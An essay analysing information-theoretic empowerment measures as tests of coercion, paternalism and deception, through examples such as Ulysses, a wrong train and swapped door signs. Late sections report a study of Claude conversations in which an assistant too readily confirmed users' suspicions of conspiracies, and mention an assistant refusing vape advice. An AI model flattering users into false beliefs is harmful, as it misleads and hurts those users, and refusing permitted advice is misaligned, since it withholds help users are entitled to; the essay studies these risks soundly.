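In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, and has them tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs to be let go. He hears the song and lives. If we measure empowerment as a capacity, then by this test, his crew coerced him.

This follows from the rule that removing some of a person's own actions, while changing nothing else, can't raise the capacity at any horizon. While the ship is passing the Sirens, an untied Ulysses can stay aboard or jump, so he has 1 bit of empowerment, and the ropes reduce it to 0. Suppose that over several years, staying aboard can lead to 16 outcomes and jumping leads to one. He then has 4 bits with the ropes and log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits, without them. The longer horizon makes the loss smaller but can't turn it into a gain, because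 the capacity includes everything an untied Ulysses could do, even standing quietly by the mast, which he certainly wouldn't do.

### Tying someone up because they asked

Effective empowerment gives a better answer here because it depends on what Ulysses would actually do. It is 0 bits if he would certainly jump, and 4 bits if the ropes hold and he goes on to one of the 16 other outcomes, each equally likely.

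But people who interfere without being asked also score well on this measure. Suppose a woman decides, after years of thought, to enter a religious order that she can never leave. Her brothers lock her in the house until the order has given her place to someone else, and she goes on to one of 16 equally likely lives. Her effective empowerment also rises from 0 to 4 bits.

The difference is that Ulysses asked his crew to tie him up. London and Heidari describe a modern equivalent, software that people install before going out drinking to stop themselves sending messages they would regret. Current versions check whether the owner is drunk with simple but detailed maths problems. Similar software could hang up on scam callers, or stop someone from buying gift cards just after receiving a suspicious message. London and Heidari think such restrictions are permissible mainly because the owners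 choose them to prevent something they can foresee, and because the restrictions are limited in time and extent.

Ulysses' request makes little difference to the result of the empowerment test. If we start the comparison in the morning, before he asks to be tied up, a crew that will do so only if he asks takes nothing away from him, since he doesn't have to ask, and the change in his empowerment is zero. If we start after he has asked, the ropes reduce his empowerment, so the crew's conduct doesn't count as help from either starting point.

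A request doesn't settle whether taking an option away is help, though, because people change their minds. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) describes people who act as if two selves took turns being in charge. He would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected, because he knows he will want to watch the late film and would rather not. Anyone who agrees to help with such a plan may later have to choose between the self who asked for help and the self who wants to be released. American law usually favored the second. You could check into a weight-loss camp but couldn't legally bind the management to keep you there once you asked to leave.

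Schelling's most difficult case comes from a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg, and he begs his sailors not to hold him down while the blacksmith sears the stump with a hot iron. Schelling first thought the sailors were plainly right, since in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. Then he wondered what the thanks would prove, since Ahab's gratitude wouldn't show that the sailors had done right if they had hurt somebody *else* to save his life. Schelling decided that he couldn't weigh an hour of extreme pain against the rest of a life, and that in approving of the sailors he was just taking sides.

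### The wrong train

Ahab knew what was about to happen to him. In other cases, people need to be stopped because they don't know what they are doing. London and Heidari adapt an example from Alan Goldman in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that she says goodbye and gets on a downtown train. Her friend steps in after her, grabs her hand and drags her off. She is annoyed until he tells her it was the wrong train.

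London and Heidari call this justified paternalism, and they think it is rare. It has four conditions, of which they take the first three from Goldman:

1. The friend knows what she would choose if she were well informed and thinking clearly, given her own goals and values.
2. She doesn't know some fact that would change her choice.
3. There is no way to tell her in time.
4. The burden that the friend imposes on her doesn't outweigh what she risks by making the mistake.

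The friend would fail the fourth condition if he injured her, or if he stopped the whole train from leaving.

The capacity falls from 1 bit to 0 when he grabs her. Before that, she could ride downtown or step off and wait for the right train, and afterwards she can only wait. She didn't know that she needed to step off, but the formula doesn't include what she knows.

The answer changes if we compare her options after the doors close with those she would have had on the train. On the platform, she can take the uptown train, take the next downtown train or stay where she is, which gives her 1.58 bits of empowerment. On the train, she could only have ridden to the next stop. A running total like the one Yang and colleagues use could therefore count the rescue as a gain. But it would show the same gain if she had wanted to go downtown and her friend had spoiled her plans.

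Read strictly, the four conditions don't cover Ahab or Ulysses, because neither of them is ignorant of a relevant fact. They may not cover the drunk person with the phone either, because he might know that he will regret the message. London and Heidari still count the software as justified paternalism, so they seem to accept the owner's earlier consent in place of ignorance.

### When other people respond

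Ulysses and the woman on the platform would both have chosen badly, but even someone who always chooses well can be better off with fewer options. In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher David Velleman gives the example of a night cashier who doesn't want to be able to open the shop's safe. He is worried that robbers would threaten him because he could open it, not that he would open it at the wrong time.

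Suppose a cashier can bring about eight different outcomes on a quiet shift, which gives him 3 bits of empowerment. If he knows the combination to the safe, he can also leave it open or shut in each case, which makes 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. As long as nobody else reacts, a manager who withholds the combination lowers the cashier's empowerment from 4 bits to 3. But if knowing the combination would certainly bring a gunman who made him choose between opening the safe and being shot, he would have only two outcomes, or 1 bit. Withholding the combination would then raise his empowerment from 1 bit to 3, and the test would correctly class this as help.

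This doesn't contradict the rule about removing actions, which applies only when the remaining actions lead to the same outcomes as before. Here the outcomes change because the robbers stay away. The calculation requires a forecast of what the robbers will do, and without one it gives the wrong answer.

Velleman builds on Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which is about how people gain by giving up options. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

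The buyer has clearly gained, but if we count only whether he ends up with the house, he has 1 bit with or without the bet. His gain shows up only if we also count what he could do with the money he saved. The seller has lost options. If he could have sold the buyer the house for $16,000, $17,000, $18,000 or $19,000, or not at all, he had 2.32 bits before the bet and has 1 bit now. The test therefore classes the buyer as coercing the seller, although he has only driven a hard bargain.

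The secret ballot is another of Schelling's examples. It makes it hard for voters to sell their votes, because they can't prove how they voted, but it also protects them from threats. Suppose an employer will fire a worker who votes the wrong way. If the employer can check, the worker can vote as told and keep the job, or vote the other way and lose it. If the ballot is secret, the worker can vote either way and keep the job. The worker has two possible outcomes in each case, so over this short horizon the test doesn't detect the protection, just as it missed the gunman's threat at a single step.

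Losing an option can also lead other people to offer new ones. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. A company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money, because its promises would be worth little. In his 1982 lectures, Schelling points out that the law will enforce many promises to other people but won't enforce a vow to yourself never to smoke again. Other people can respond to a promise by lending you money or signing a contract, which can raise your empowerment. If nobody responds to a vow, keeping it only removes options.

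Gerald Dworkin's 1982 essay *Is more choice better than less?* extended the argument beyond bargaining. In *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension of Patient Choice?*, Stanners (2017) counts seven ways Dworkin thought an extra option could do harm. They include the effort of deciding, being held responsible for the result, and pressure to choose what everyone else is choosing.

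Some of these cases involve no gain in empowerment. Velleman gives the example of an unwelcome dinner invitation. Before it arrives, you will miss the dinner without doing anything. Afterwards you can attend or refuse, and you may like both less than never having been asked. Your empowerment has gone from 0 bits to 1, so by this test the host has helped you. Velleman adds that withholding such an option isn't paternalistic in the usual derogatory sense, because it doesn't imply that you would choose unwisely.

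### Which lives have to stay open

London and Heidari's model is more flexible than the empowerment test because it doesn't treat all options alike. It starts with *Q*, the set of all lives open to a person given their resources, their own characteristics (such as being able to read) and their society. Each life is a combination of things the person can do and be.

Some of these lives keep the person at or above a minimum level of each basic capability, and these make up the smaller set *Q\**. The basic capabilities, such as bodily health, come from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten.

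The third set, *M*(*Q*, *v*), contains the best lives by the person's own considered values, *v*. These values rate each life separately on each of the person's goals. One life is better than another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. The best lives are those that no other available life beats:

$$M(Q,v) = \{\,b \in Q : \text{no } b' \in Q \text{ is better than } b \text{ by } v\,\}$$

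Suppose Nora cares about music and family, and four lives are open to her. The numbers are her own ratings out of ten.

| Life | Music | Family | Above the minimum? | One of the best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touring with an orchestra | 9 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching music near home | 5 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Working in an office | 2 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Busking and sleeping rough | 6 | 1 | No | No |

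Touring and teaching are both best lives, because neither beats the other on both goals. Teaching beats the office job, and touring beats busking.

London and Heidari then set two conditions for permissible influence:

1. If *Q\** contained at least one life before the influence, it must still contain at least one afterwards.
2. For every life in *M*(*Q*, *v*), the person must still have a life open to them that is at least as good by their own values.

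Both conditions allow *Q* to shrink. If someone makes it impossible for Nora to work in the office or live on the street, she loses half her options, or 1 bit of empowerment, but both conditions hold. If someone stops her from touring and leaves the other three lives alone, she loses only 0.42 bits, but this breaks the second condition, because none of the other lives is as good for her music. The model therefore allows the larger loss and forbids the smaller one. (Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that an influence is permissible, since London and Heidari present them as necessary but not sufficient.)

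Ulysses' crew passes this test, assuming none of his best possible lives ended in drowning. The brothers fail it if life in the religious order was the best one open to the woman and no other life would be as good, even though they raised her effective empowerment.

The model also handles trivial options well. London and Heidari give the example of a smart speaker that plays music when you speak to it, so you don't have to find your phone. The speaker adds something to *Q*, but for many people it improves neither *Q\** nor their best lives, so London and Heidari call it only a *weak* benefit. A *meaningful* benefit requires an improvement in *Q\** or in the person's best lives. Bringing 1,022 more colours of paint to the woman who couldn't leave her house would also be a weak benefit, unless painting mattered a great deal to her. Repairing her front door would probably be a meaningful benefit.

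### Permission is not yet help

A restriction that meets the two conditions is allowed, but it doesn't necessarily help. London and Heidari hold that an influence helps with someone's life plans only if it meets the second condition and also opens up a life that is better than one of the person's previous best lives.

A restriction that only removes lives can't do this. Every life that remains was already in *Q*, and by definition nothing in *Q* was better than a life in *M*(*Q*, *v*). So this part of the model has much the same limitation as the capacity. It can find nothing wrong with the crew's ropes, but it can't classify them as help. (London and Heidari's formula for a weak benefit has the opposite problem. Read literally, it is met when someone merely removes the option a person likes least, though their explanation in words rules this out.)

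Yet they call dragging the woman off the train a form of assistance, and that seems right. One way to get this result from the model is to be stricter about which lives are open to her. London and Heidari count information as a resource, so we could say that going uptown wasn't open to her while she thought she was on the right train. On that reading, her friend gave her an option instead of removing one. We could say something similar about Ulysses, if surviving the Sirens without ropes was beyond him. But then we would have to decide how much of a person's ignorance and weakness to consider when listing what they can do, and the capacity formula accounts for neither.

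### Someone has to know what people value

The larger drawback is that the model needs *v*. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for avoiding this: people's goals change, we may be unable to identify them, and predictions of them are always uncertain. It instead assumes a model of how people would behave *if* they had various goals. Because the empowerment test doesn't use Nora's preferences, it can't distinguish her orchestra from her office job, but it also avoids mistakes about which she prefers.

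London and Heidari warn that someone who acts paternalistically is likely to be overconfident about what the other person values, and that such mistakes will probably be common. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose people board the wrong train once in every 100 times, and an assistant can judge with 95% accuracy whether someone has made a mistake. In 10,000 boardings, it would correctly pull 95 people off the train, but it would also pull off 495 who were on the right one. People usually know where they are going, so even a fairly accurate assistant would mostly interfere with people who were doing what they meant to do.

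Paternalism is unjustified if it fails any one of the four conditions. In London and Heidari's example, someone who cares about an older relative's safety installs a system that monitors the relative and reports back. If the relative cares more about privacy, the system serves the installer's idea of a good life rather than the relative's. London and Heidari say they don't currently intend their model to become software that automatically checks whether a system complies with it, so it is a less direct rival to the empowerment test, which people can at least calculate in a simulation.

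Other researchers have found the same difficulty in systems that try to infer what users really want. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that an assistant that infers people's "true" values without principled constraints may read arbitrary meanings into their behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system that infers users' motivations from what they do. It lists paternalism among the system's risks and suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI that replaces a user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good.

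*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that an assistant with a duty to act in the user's best interests should give guidance and leave the decision to the user. Its example is a user who asks for advice on the best vape, which the assistant might refuse to give because vaping is probably bad for them. I think leaving the decision to the user is right for vapes, but it wouldn't have got the woman off the train.

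Even perfect knowledge of what someone wants at each moment wouldn't tell us which wants are their considered values. London and Heidari distinguish considered values from passing preferences and treat the values as fixed. Schelling is less sure that we can judge fairly which wants are which, because he writes only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed never gets to argue its case. He mentions the philosopher Jon Elster's suggestion that the authentic self is the one that plans ahead and tries to restrain the other. That would favour the Ulysses who ordered his crew to tie him up, but it seems to assume that planning ahead is what makes a self authentic.

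The drunk-messaging software avoids most of these problems because its owners decide for themselves what it should block. It still has to detect when they are drunk, and a maths test may also block sober people who are bad at maths.

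## Can deception leave a person's options intact?

The woman on the subway platform got on the wrong train because she was absorbed in a conversation. Suppose instead that a stranger had falsely told her the train was going uptown. The trains would have run to the same places and she could still have waited for the right one, so the lie would have affected her choice without removing any of her options.

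In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). He also treats having enough options and being free from coercion and manipulation as separate requirements for an autonomous life. If he is right, a measure of options alone will miss part of what matters for autonomy.

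The contrast doesn't fit every kind of manipulation. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man makes it clear that he will withdraw his friendship if a woman does what she had planned. She can no longer carry out her plan and keep his friendship, so she has lost a combination of options, much as the gunman's victim did. On Joel Rudinow's account, as *Manipulative Actions* describes it, manipulation involves manoeuvring someone into a situation with very few options.

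Raz's contrast fits deception better. Carroll and colleagues define a deceiver as someone who intends to make another person believe something the deceiver thinks is false. They write that coercion leaves the victim's ability to decide intact and relies on it, because the victim rationally picks the only option the coercer leaves open.

### Two doors

Suppose Clara is in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to room A and the right door to room B, and each door has a sign naming a room. Clara has never been there before, and she believes the signs and whatever people tell her. She is equally likely to want either room. She has to go through one door and won't have time to try the other.

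| What someone does | Capacity | Effective empowerment | Chance that Clara reaches the room she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the right sign on each door | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Swaps the signs | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% |
| Falsely tells her that the right door is locked | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| Rebuilds both doors so that they lead to room A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |

With the signs swapped, Clara opens the wrong door every time, but she still opens each door half the time, and each still leads to a different room. If she thinks the right-hand door is locked, she always goes left, which takes her where she wants to go half the time. Rebuilding the doors gives her the same chance of reaching the room she wants, but nothing she does now affects where she ends up.

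If we use the capacity and compare each case with correct signs, only the rebuilding counts as coercion under the empowerment test. Swapping the signs leaves Clara's empowerment unchanged, although it is the worst of the three for her. It seems fair not to call the swap coercion, because lying to people is different from coercing them, but the test would give the same result for someone who walked past and left the signs alone.

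### Why the measures miss it

The capacity depends on where each action leads and not on where Clara thinks it leads. A lie can change how she chooses between the doors, but the capacity is a maximum over every way in which she could choose. If an influencer changes only her beliefs, the maximum stays the same, at any horizon, as long as we don't count her beliefs as part of the outcome. (This is also why the gunman's bluff left his victim with all 12 of her outcomes.)

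A lie to somebody else can lower Clara's capacity. If someone falsely tells a guard that she isn't allowed into room B, and the guard blocks the right door, only one outcome is possible and her capacity is 0 bits. The test would detect this loss because the guard has changed what her actions can bring about.

Deception can also affect the capacity, and even raise it, if we measure outcomes by what the agent perceives, as Klyubin and colleagues did. Suppose a gardener controls the heating in a distant greenhouse with a dial that has eight settings, and can see the temperature only on a display. A dishonest builder has connected the dial to the display but not to the heating. The gardener has 3 bits of empowerment if we measure outcomes at the display, but none if we measure them by the temperature of the greenhouse. If the builder had instead connected the heating properly and frozen the display,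 these figures would be reversed.

A fall in effective empowerment doesn't distinguish a lie from a useful warning. Effective empowerment depends on how Clara actually behaves, so it falls when someone falsely tells her that the right door is locked. But it would fall by the same amount if a friend truthfully warned her that room B was full of wasps and she always went left as a result.

It misses the swapped signs altogether, because mutual information ignores what outcomes are called. If *g* is any one-to-one way of exchanging outcomes, then

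$$I(A;\,g(S)) = I(A;\,S)$$

Here, *A* is the sign Clara follows, *S* is the room she would reach if the signs were correct, and *g* swaps the two rooms. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on which room has which probability, so the swap leaves it unchanged. An observer who knows about the swap and finds Clara in room B can still work out that she followed the sign for room A.

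The same is true for any number of doors. If someone shuffled the signs on ten doors at random, and Clara was equally likely to want any of the ten rooms, she would still have 3.32 bits on both measures. But on average, she would reach the room she wanted only one time in ten.

Measuring the information between the room Clara *wants* and the room she reaches doesn't detect the swap either. With the two signs swapped, she always reaches the room she didn't want, so what she wants still determines where she goes, and the result is again 1 bit. If someone instead tossed a coin each day to decide whether to swap the signs, the information would fall to 0 bits, although she would now reach the right room half the time. A measure that detects the swap must depend on whether the room she reaches *matches* the one she wants.

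The theorem that Myers and colleagues proved about empowerment and reward doesn't help Clara either, because it assumes that people usually take the actions that are really better for them. If the signs stayed swapped and she never noticed, her reward would always be zero. The theorem would then imply that her effective empowerment is also zero, but it is 1 bit. The theorem therefore can't apply to someone who keeps acting on this kind of false belief.

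In practice, she would probably notice the swap. If she visits the hallway on ten days, she will discover it on the first day and can reach the right room on the other nine. The lie about the lock is harder to discover, because it gives her a reason not to try the door. If she goes on believing it, she will reach the room she wants on only about five of the ten days. So the lie about the lock does more damage over time, even though the swap is worse for a single visit.

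### If information is a resource

London and Heidari count information, such as knowing about a job opening, as a resource. A defender of the empowerment test could therefore reply that by taking away information, a lie also takes away the options that depend on it.

This reply should be taken seriously because counting options without regard to knowledge can give strange results. A thief who doesn't know the code to a safe can still press any six digits, including the right ones. Opening the safe therefore counts toward the capacity as one of the thief's options, although the chance of guessing the code on the first try is one in a million. When we calculated the night cashier's empowerment, we counted opening the safe as an option only if he knew the combination, so we were already treating information as a resource.

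To apply the reply to Clara, we need a new definition of an option, in which a room is open to her only if, given what she believes, she would reach it if she wanted to. Both rooms are open to her when the signs are correct, but neither is when the signs are swapped, because she would end up in the room she didn't want. Only one room is open to her if she thinks the right door is locked, or if both doors lead to room A.

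This sensibly makes the swap the greatest loss and the lie about the lock a loss equal to the rebuilding. But dividing the number of open rooms by two gives exactly the last column of the table, the chance that Clara reaches the room she wants. The repaired count therefore measures how well she would do at each of her possible goals. It also no longer works with the formula for empowerment, because the count can be zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Ordinary empowerment never has this problem, because an agent's actions always have at least one outcome.

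The repair also makes options less objective. Two people facing the same doors can have different options if one has misread a sign, and Clara could lose an option just by forgetting which door is which. Calculating her options would require knowing what she believes, whereas the original test required knowing only what her actions would do.

London and Heidari's model suggests a compromise, since it counts any resource that a person can practically obtain. If Clara could easily have looked through a window to see which room was which, the correct information was available to her, and both rooms were arguably still open. If she had no way to check, the swap removed both options. On this view, whether a lie removes an option depends on how hard it is to discover the truth. That seems reasonable for a fire exit hidden behind a curtain, but it is awkward for ordinary lies, which often work because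 the victim trusts the liar and doesn't check. Somebody would also have to decide how much checking to expect of people, which the formula for empowerment can't determine.

In London and Heidari's account, a deceiver shapes the information available to someone so that the person chooses what the deceiver prefers over what they would otherwise have chosen. The deceiver might hide an option, misrepresent whether the person can achieve it, or make it look worse than it is. London and Heidari don't define deception as a loss of options.

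Treating information as a resource works well for the first two methods, but it doesn't help much with the third. Suppose the warning about the wasps is a lie. Clara knows which door leads to room B and could go there, so both rooms are open to her even on the new definition. But she no longer wants room B, so she always goes to room A and gets what she wants. If she had known the truth, she would have wanted room B half the time. To detect this loss, we would have to know what she would have wanted without the lie.

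In one version of London and Heidari's monitoring example, the older person uses the system because someone has hidden how much it records. The older person may know how to switch it off, but doesn't know there is a reason to. Someone can also deceive without saying anything false. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real plane crashes.

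Sometimes a deceived person still understands their options correctly. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer gets his friends to whitewash a fence by pretending to enjoy it. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan points out that the friends don't have to do it, and that Tom doesn't mislead them, in the usual sense, about what the job is. He misleads them about how much he likes it, which makes the job more attractive to them. Greenspan doubts that manipulation always interferes with freedom, at least any more than people's ordinary dealings with one another do.

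### Real conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment, from their study of Claude conversations, suits cases like Clara's much better. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or that their value judgments or actions don't fit their own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead this person to believe that the forest is only degraded scrubland, or subtly pressure them to rank economic needs above the forest, against their own values. Or the person might be short of time and ask the assistant to write a public comment, which then fails to reflect what they think. In this last case, the person could still have written their own comment, but Sharma and colleagues count them as disempowered because the definition concerns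 "outcomes, not capacities".

Situational disempowerment and a loss of options can each occur without the other. Sharma and colleagues hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of the situation. A prisoner in a locked cell who understands the situation and acts on their own values would not be situationally disempowered, but might have close to 0 bits of empowerment. Clara still has 1 bit when someone swaps the signs, but she is situationally disempowered because she is wrong about where the doors lead.

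By this definition, any inaccurate belief is somewhat disempowering, even if nobody else caused it. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor argues against a similar claim about autonomy, the common view that people's decisions are less autonomous when they rest on ignorance or false beliefs. If Taylor is right, the false beliefs that deception produces can't alone explain what is wrong with it.

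Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations, all from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A transcript usually doesn't show a user's values or what the user did afterwards, so the ratings mainly measure the *potential* for disempowerment.

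The model classified 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300) as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

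Evidence of actual distortion was less common. The model detected signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since someone who later regrets taking the assistant's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

The rates of severe potential are also fairly rough. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, and the model could be within one level and still rate a conversation severe when a person would rate it moderate.

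Distorted beliefs most often started when the assistant agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, for example that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them, and the user then built on its answer. It was less common for them to start with the assistant making something up. Agreeing too readily fits Carroll and colleagues' definition of deception only if the assistant intended to create a belief that it took to be false, which the study didn't try to establish. So the study measures the risk of distorted beliefs, values and actions, whether or not anyone was deceiving the user.

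Sharma and colleagues don't measure lost options, and they leave to future work the question of how AI might narrow the range of actions available to people. Distorted beliefs can still lead to such losses. Some users ended relationships, lost money or became isolated after acting on what the assistant had confirmed. Capacity measured during the conversation wouldn't reflect these losses, because the users could still have decided not to act. A running total like Yang and colleagues' could reflect them later, but only if we knew how the users would have fared with an assistant that disagreed with them.

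In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower. This held for all three kinds of distortion. But where there were signs that a distortion had actually happened, users still gave above-average ratings if it affected their beliefs, and much lower ones if it affected their value judgments or actions.

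Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret, which is often among the signs of distorted values and actions. Some users regretted sending a message the assistant had written, so they knew something had gone wrong. Users who had come to believe something false mostly kept believing it, as Clara would if she never tried the right door. But users rated whole conversations, and we don't know how they would have rated an assistant that contradicted them.

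## Does a measure that includes beliefs and mistakes repair the test?

Once we counted only the rooms Clara would reach if she wanted to, the count became a measure of how well she would do at each of her possible goals. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a similar measure that also allows for chance and mistakes, which they call ICCEA ("informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous") power. They designed it for an AI system to increase, not as a test of coercion, but we can substitute it for channel capacity in the empowerment test and see which verdicts change.

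### From goals to bits

A goal here is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, such as being in room A. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each goal on a list of possible goals, predict how the person would act if they had that goal. The prediction takes account of their habits, what they expect others to do, and how often they make mistakes.
2. Work out the actual chance that they would reach the goal by acting that way. This can differ from the chance they would give themselves, because their expectations may be wrong.
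3. Raise each chance to the power ζ (zeta), a number above 1.
4. Add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm.

$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_g^{\,\zeta}$$

*W* is the person's ICCEA power in bits, and *V_g* is their chance of reaching goal *g*. Someone who can reach any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power, as with ordinary empowerment. *W* can be calculated without knowing which goal the person has.

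The exponent ζ penalises unreliability. Suppose a café lets you choose between two coin tosses, one for tea or coffee and one for juice or milk. Your choice has a capacity of 1 bit, because anyone who sees your drink can tell which toss you picked. But if you wanted a particular drink, you would get it only half the time. With ζ = 2, your ICCEA power is log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits, while a direct choice between tea and juice would give you 1 bit.

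Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With *k* goals, someone in full control has log₂ *k* bits, and someone who reaches each goal with probability 1/*k*, whatever they do, has −log₂ *k* bits.

For a single choice in which every outcome is a goal, they prove that ICCEA power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as the channel capacity if the person makes no mistakes. For example, the lock that sticks half the time has a capacity of 0.32 bits. The person can keep the door shut with certainty and open it half the time, so their ICCEA power is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. (With ζ = 2 it is log₂ 1.25, which happens to equal the capacity.) If the person makes mistakes, ICCEA power can fall below the capacity, because mistakes lower ICCEA power and leave the capacity unchanged.

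Even when people make no mistakes, the two measures often disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, generated 1,000 random one-step worlds with 50 states each. The simulated people always chose the best action for their goal. The rank correlation between capacity and a score that rises with ICCEA power was 0.58, so the two put about four in five pairs of states in the same order.

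### Clara's doors again

With ζ = 2, and a Clara who believes what she reads and hears and never slips, the hallway with two doors looks like this:

| What someone does | Chance of reaching A if she wants A | Chance of reaching B if she wants B | ICCEA power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the right sign on each door | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Leaves the doors unmarked | 50% | 50% | −1 bit |
| Swaps the signs | 0% | 0% | minus infinity |
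| Falsely tells her that the right door is locked | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Rebuilds both doors so that they lead to room A | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

The infinite loss disappears if Clara sometimes slips. Heitzig and Potham model slips with a parameter β, which represents the person's rationality. The chance of each action is proportional to e^(β*Q*), where *Q* is how likely the person thinks the action is to succeed. If Clara is sure that one door is right and the other wrong, she picks the first with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), which is 95% at β = 3. Her power is then 0.86 bits with the right signs and −7.80 bits with the signs swapped. The swap does more harm the more reliably she follows the signs.

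So this measure detects the lie that both versions of empowerment missed, and it ranks the swap as the worst of the five cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this point. In their example, a device gives people what they want 90% of the time and fails the other 10% in the same way whatever they wanted. If someone rewires it to swap the results of two requests, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about what the person wanted, but the success rate drops from 90% to zero.

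The test would still wrongly classify the swap, which is a lie, as coercion. The figures also depend on how we describe Clara's beliefs. In Heitzig and Potham's main equations, people can be wrong about what other people or the robot will do, but they know where each action leads. To get the figures in the table, we therefore have to treat following signs as a habit of Clara's.

They also give a version for people who can't see everything, but it gives a worse answer, even though it looks more suitable. Read literally, it averages a person's success over the states that the person *thinks* possible, so if Clara trusts the swapped signs completely, it gives her the full 1 bit. It would reflect the lie only if it used the doors' actual destinations.

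The unmarked doors match an example in the paper, in which a robot can do task A or task B and a person has two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess, and their power is −1 bit. If the robot ignores the buttons and does A, the person has 0 bits, since they get one of their two possible goals for certain. Labelling the buttons and committing to the labels gives the person more power than either if they would press the right button more than 71% of the time.

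Heitzig and Potham get this result by assuming that people expect the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. They say they assume this to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. That is sensible when designing a robot, but a test of influence on real people has to be based on what they actually expect.

Their follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, accepts any model of how people behave, which makes Clara's habit easier to include. It derives the same formula from a list of axioms, but requires every state to belong to some goal. A person has therefore always attained at least one goal, so their power is never negative. If being in the hallway counts as one of Clara's goals and we ignore the small discount for delay, she has 1.58 bits of power with the right signs, 0.58 with none and 0 with the signs swapped. The order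 stays the same, but the lie now reduces her power by much less.

ICCEA power also handles the gunman's bluff better. Suppose his victim would hand over her money whatever she had hoped to do in the next few weeks. She can then reach only four of her 12 outcomes, so her power falls from 3.58 bits to 2, whether or not the gun is loaded. A charity collector who persuades her to give the same amount doesn't reduce her power. If she had wanted one of the eight outcomes that required the money, she would have kept it and succeeded, so all 12 still count. Effective empowerment couldn't distinguish these two cases.

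But the measure still classifies the gunman as a helper if he also offers a passport and a plane ticket. By complying, his victim can reach 20 outcomes, or 4.32 bits, and the formula counts them regardless of how he got her to comply.

### How many options are too many?

Mistakes become more important when a person has many options. Suppose that a robot can give someone any number *k* of options, each of which leads to a different goal. For any one goal, one option is right and *k* − 1 are wrong, so the person picks the right one with a chance of e^β/(e^β + *k* − 1). Their ICCEA power is therefore

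$$W = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 \frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + k - 1}$$

The first term rises as the menu grows, and the second falls because mistakes become more likely. Power is greatest where the two effects cancel, which we find by setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero:

$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{\zeta}{e^\beta + k - 1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{e^\beta - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

At β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options. The capacity has no such peak:

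| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Capacity | ICCEA power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1 bit | 0.86 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 bits | 1.51 bits |
| 1,024 | 2% | 10 bits | −1.40 bits |

The first and last rows apply to the woman whose robot brought her 1,022 more colours of paint. Her capacity rose by 9 bits, but if her β is 3, her ICCEA power falls by 2.26 bits, so the test now wrongly counts bringing the paint as coercion, though that much paint may well be a nuisance.

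The menu that scores highest has 19 options, and the person gets the wrong thing 47% of the time. Many people would rather have five options and get what they want 83% of the time, although that menu scores only 1.80 bits. A larger ζ favours smaller menus. At ζ = 3, the highest-scoring menu has about 10 options, and the person chooses correctly 69% of the time. As ζ approaches 1, the highest-scoring size grows without limit.

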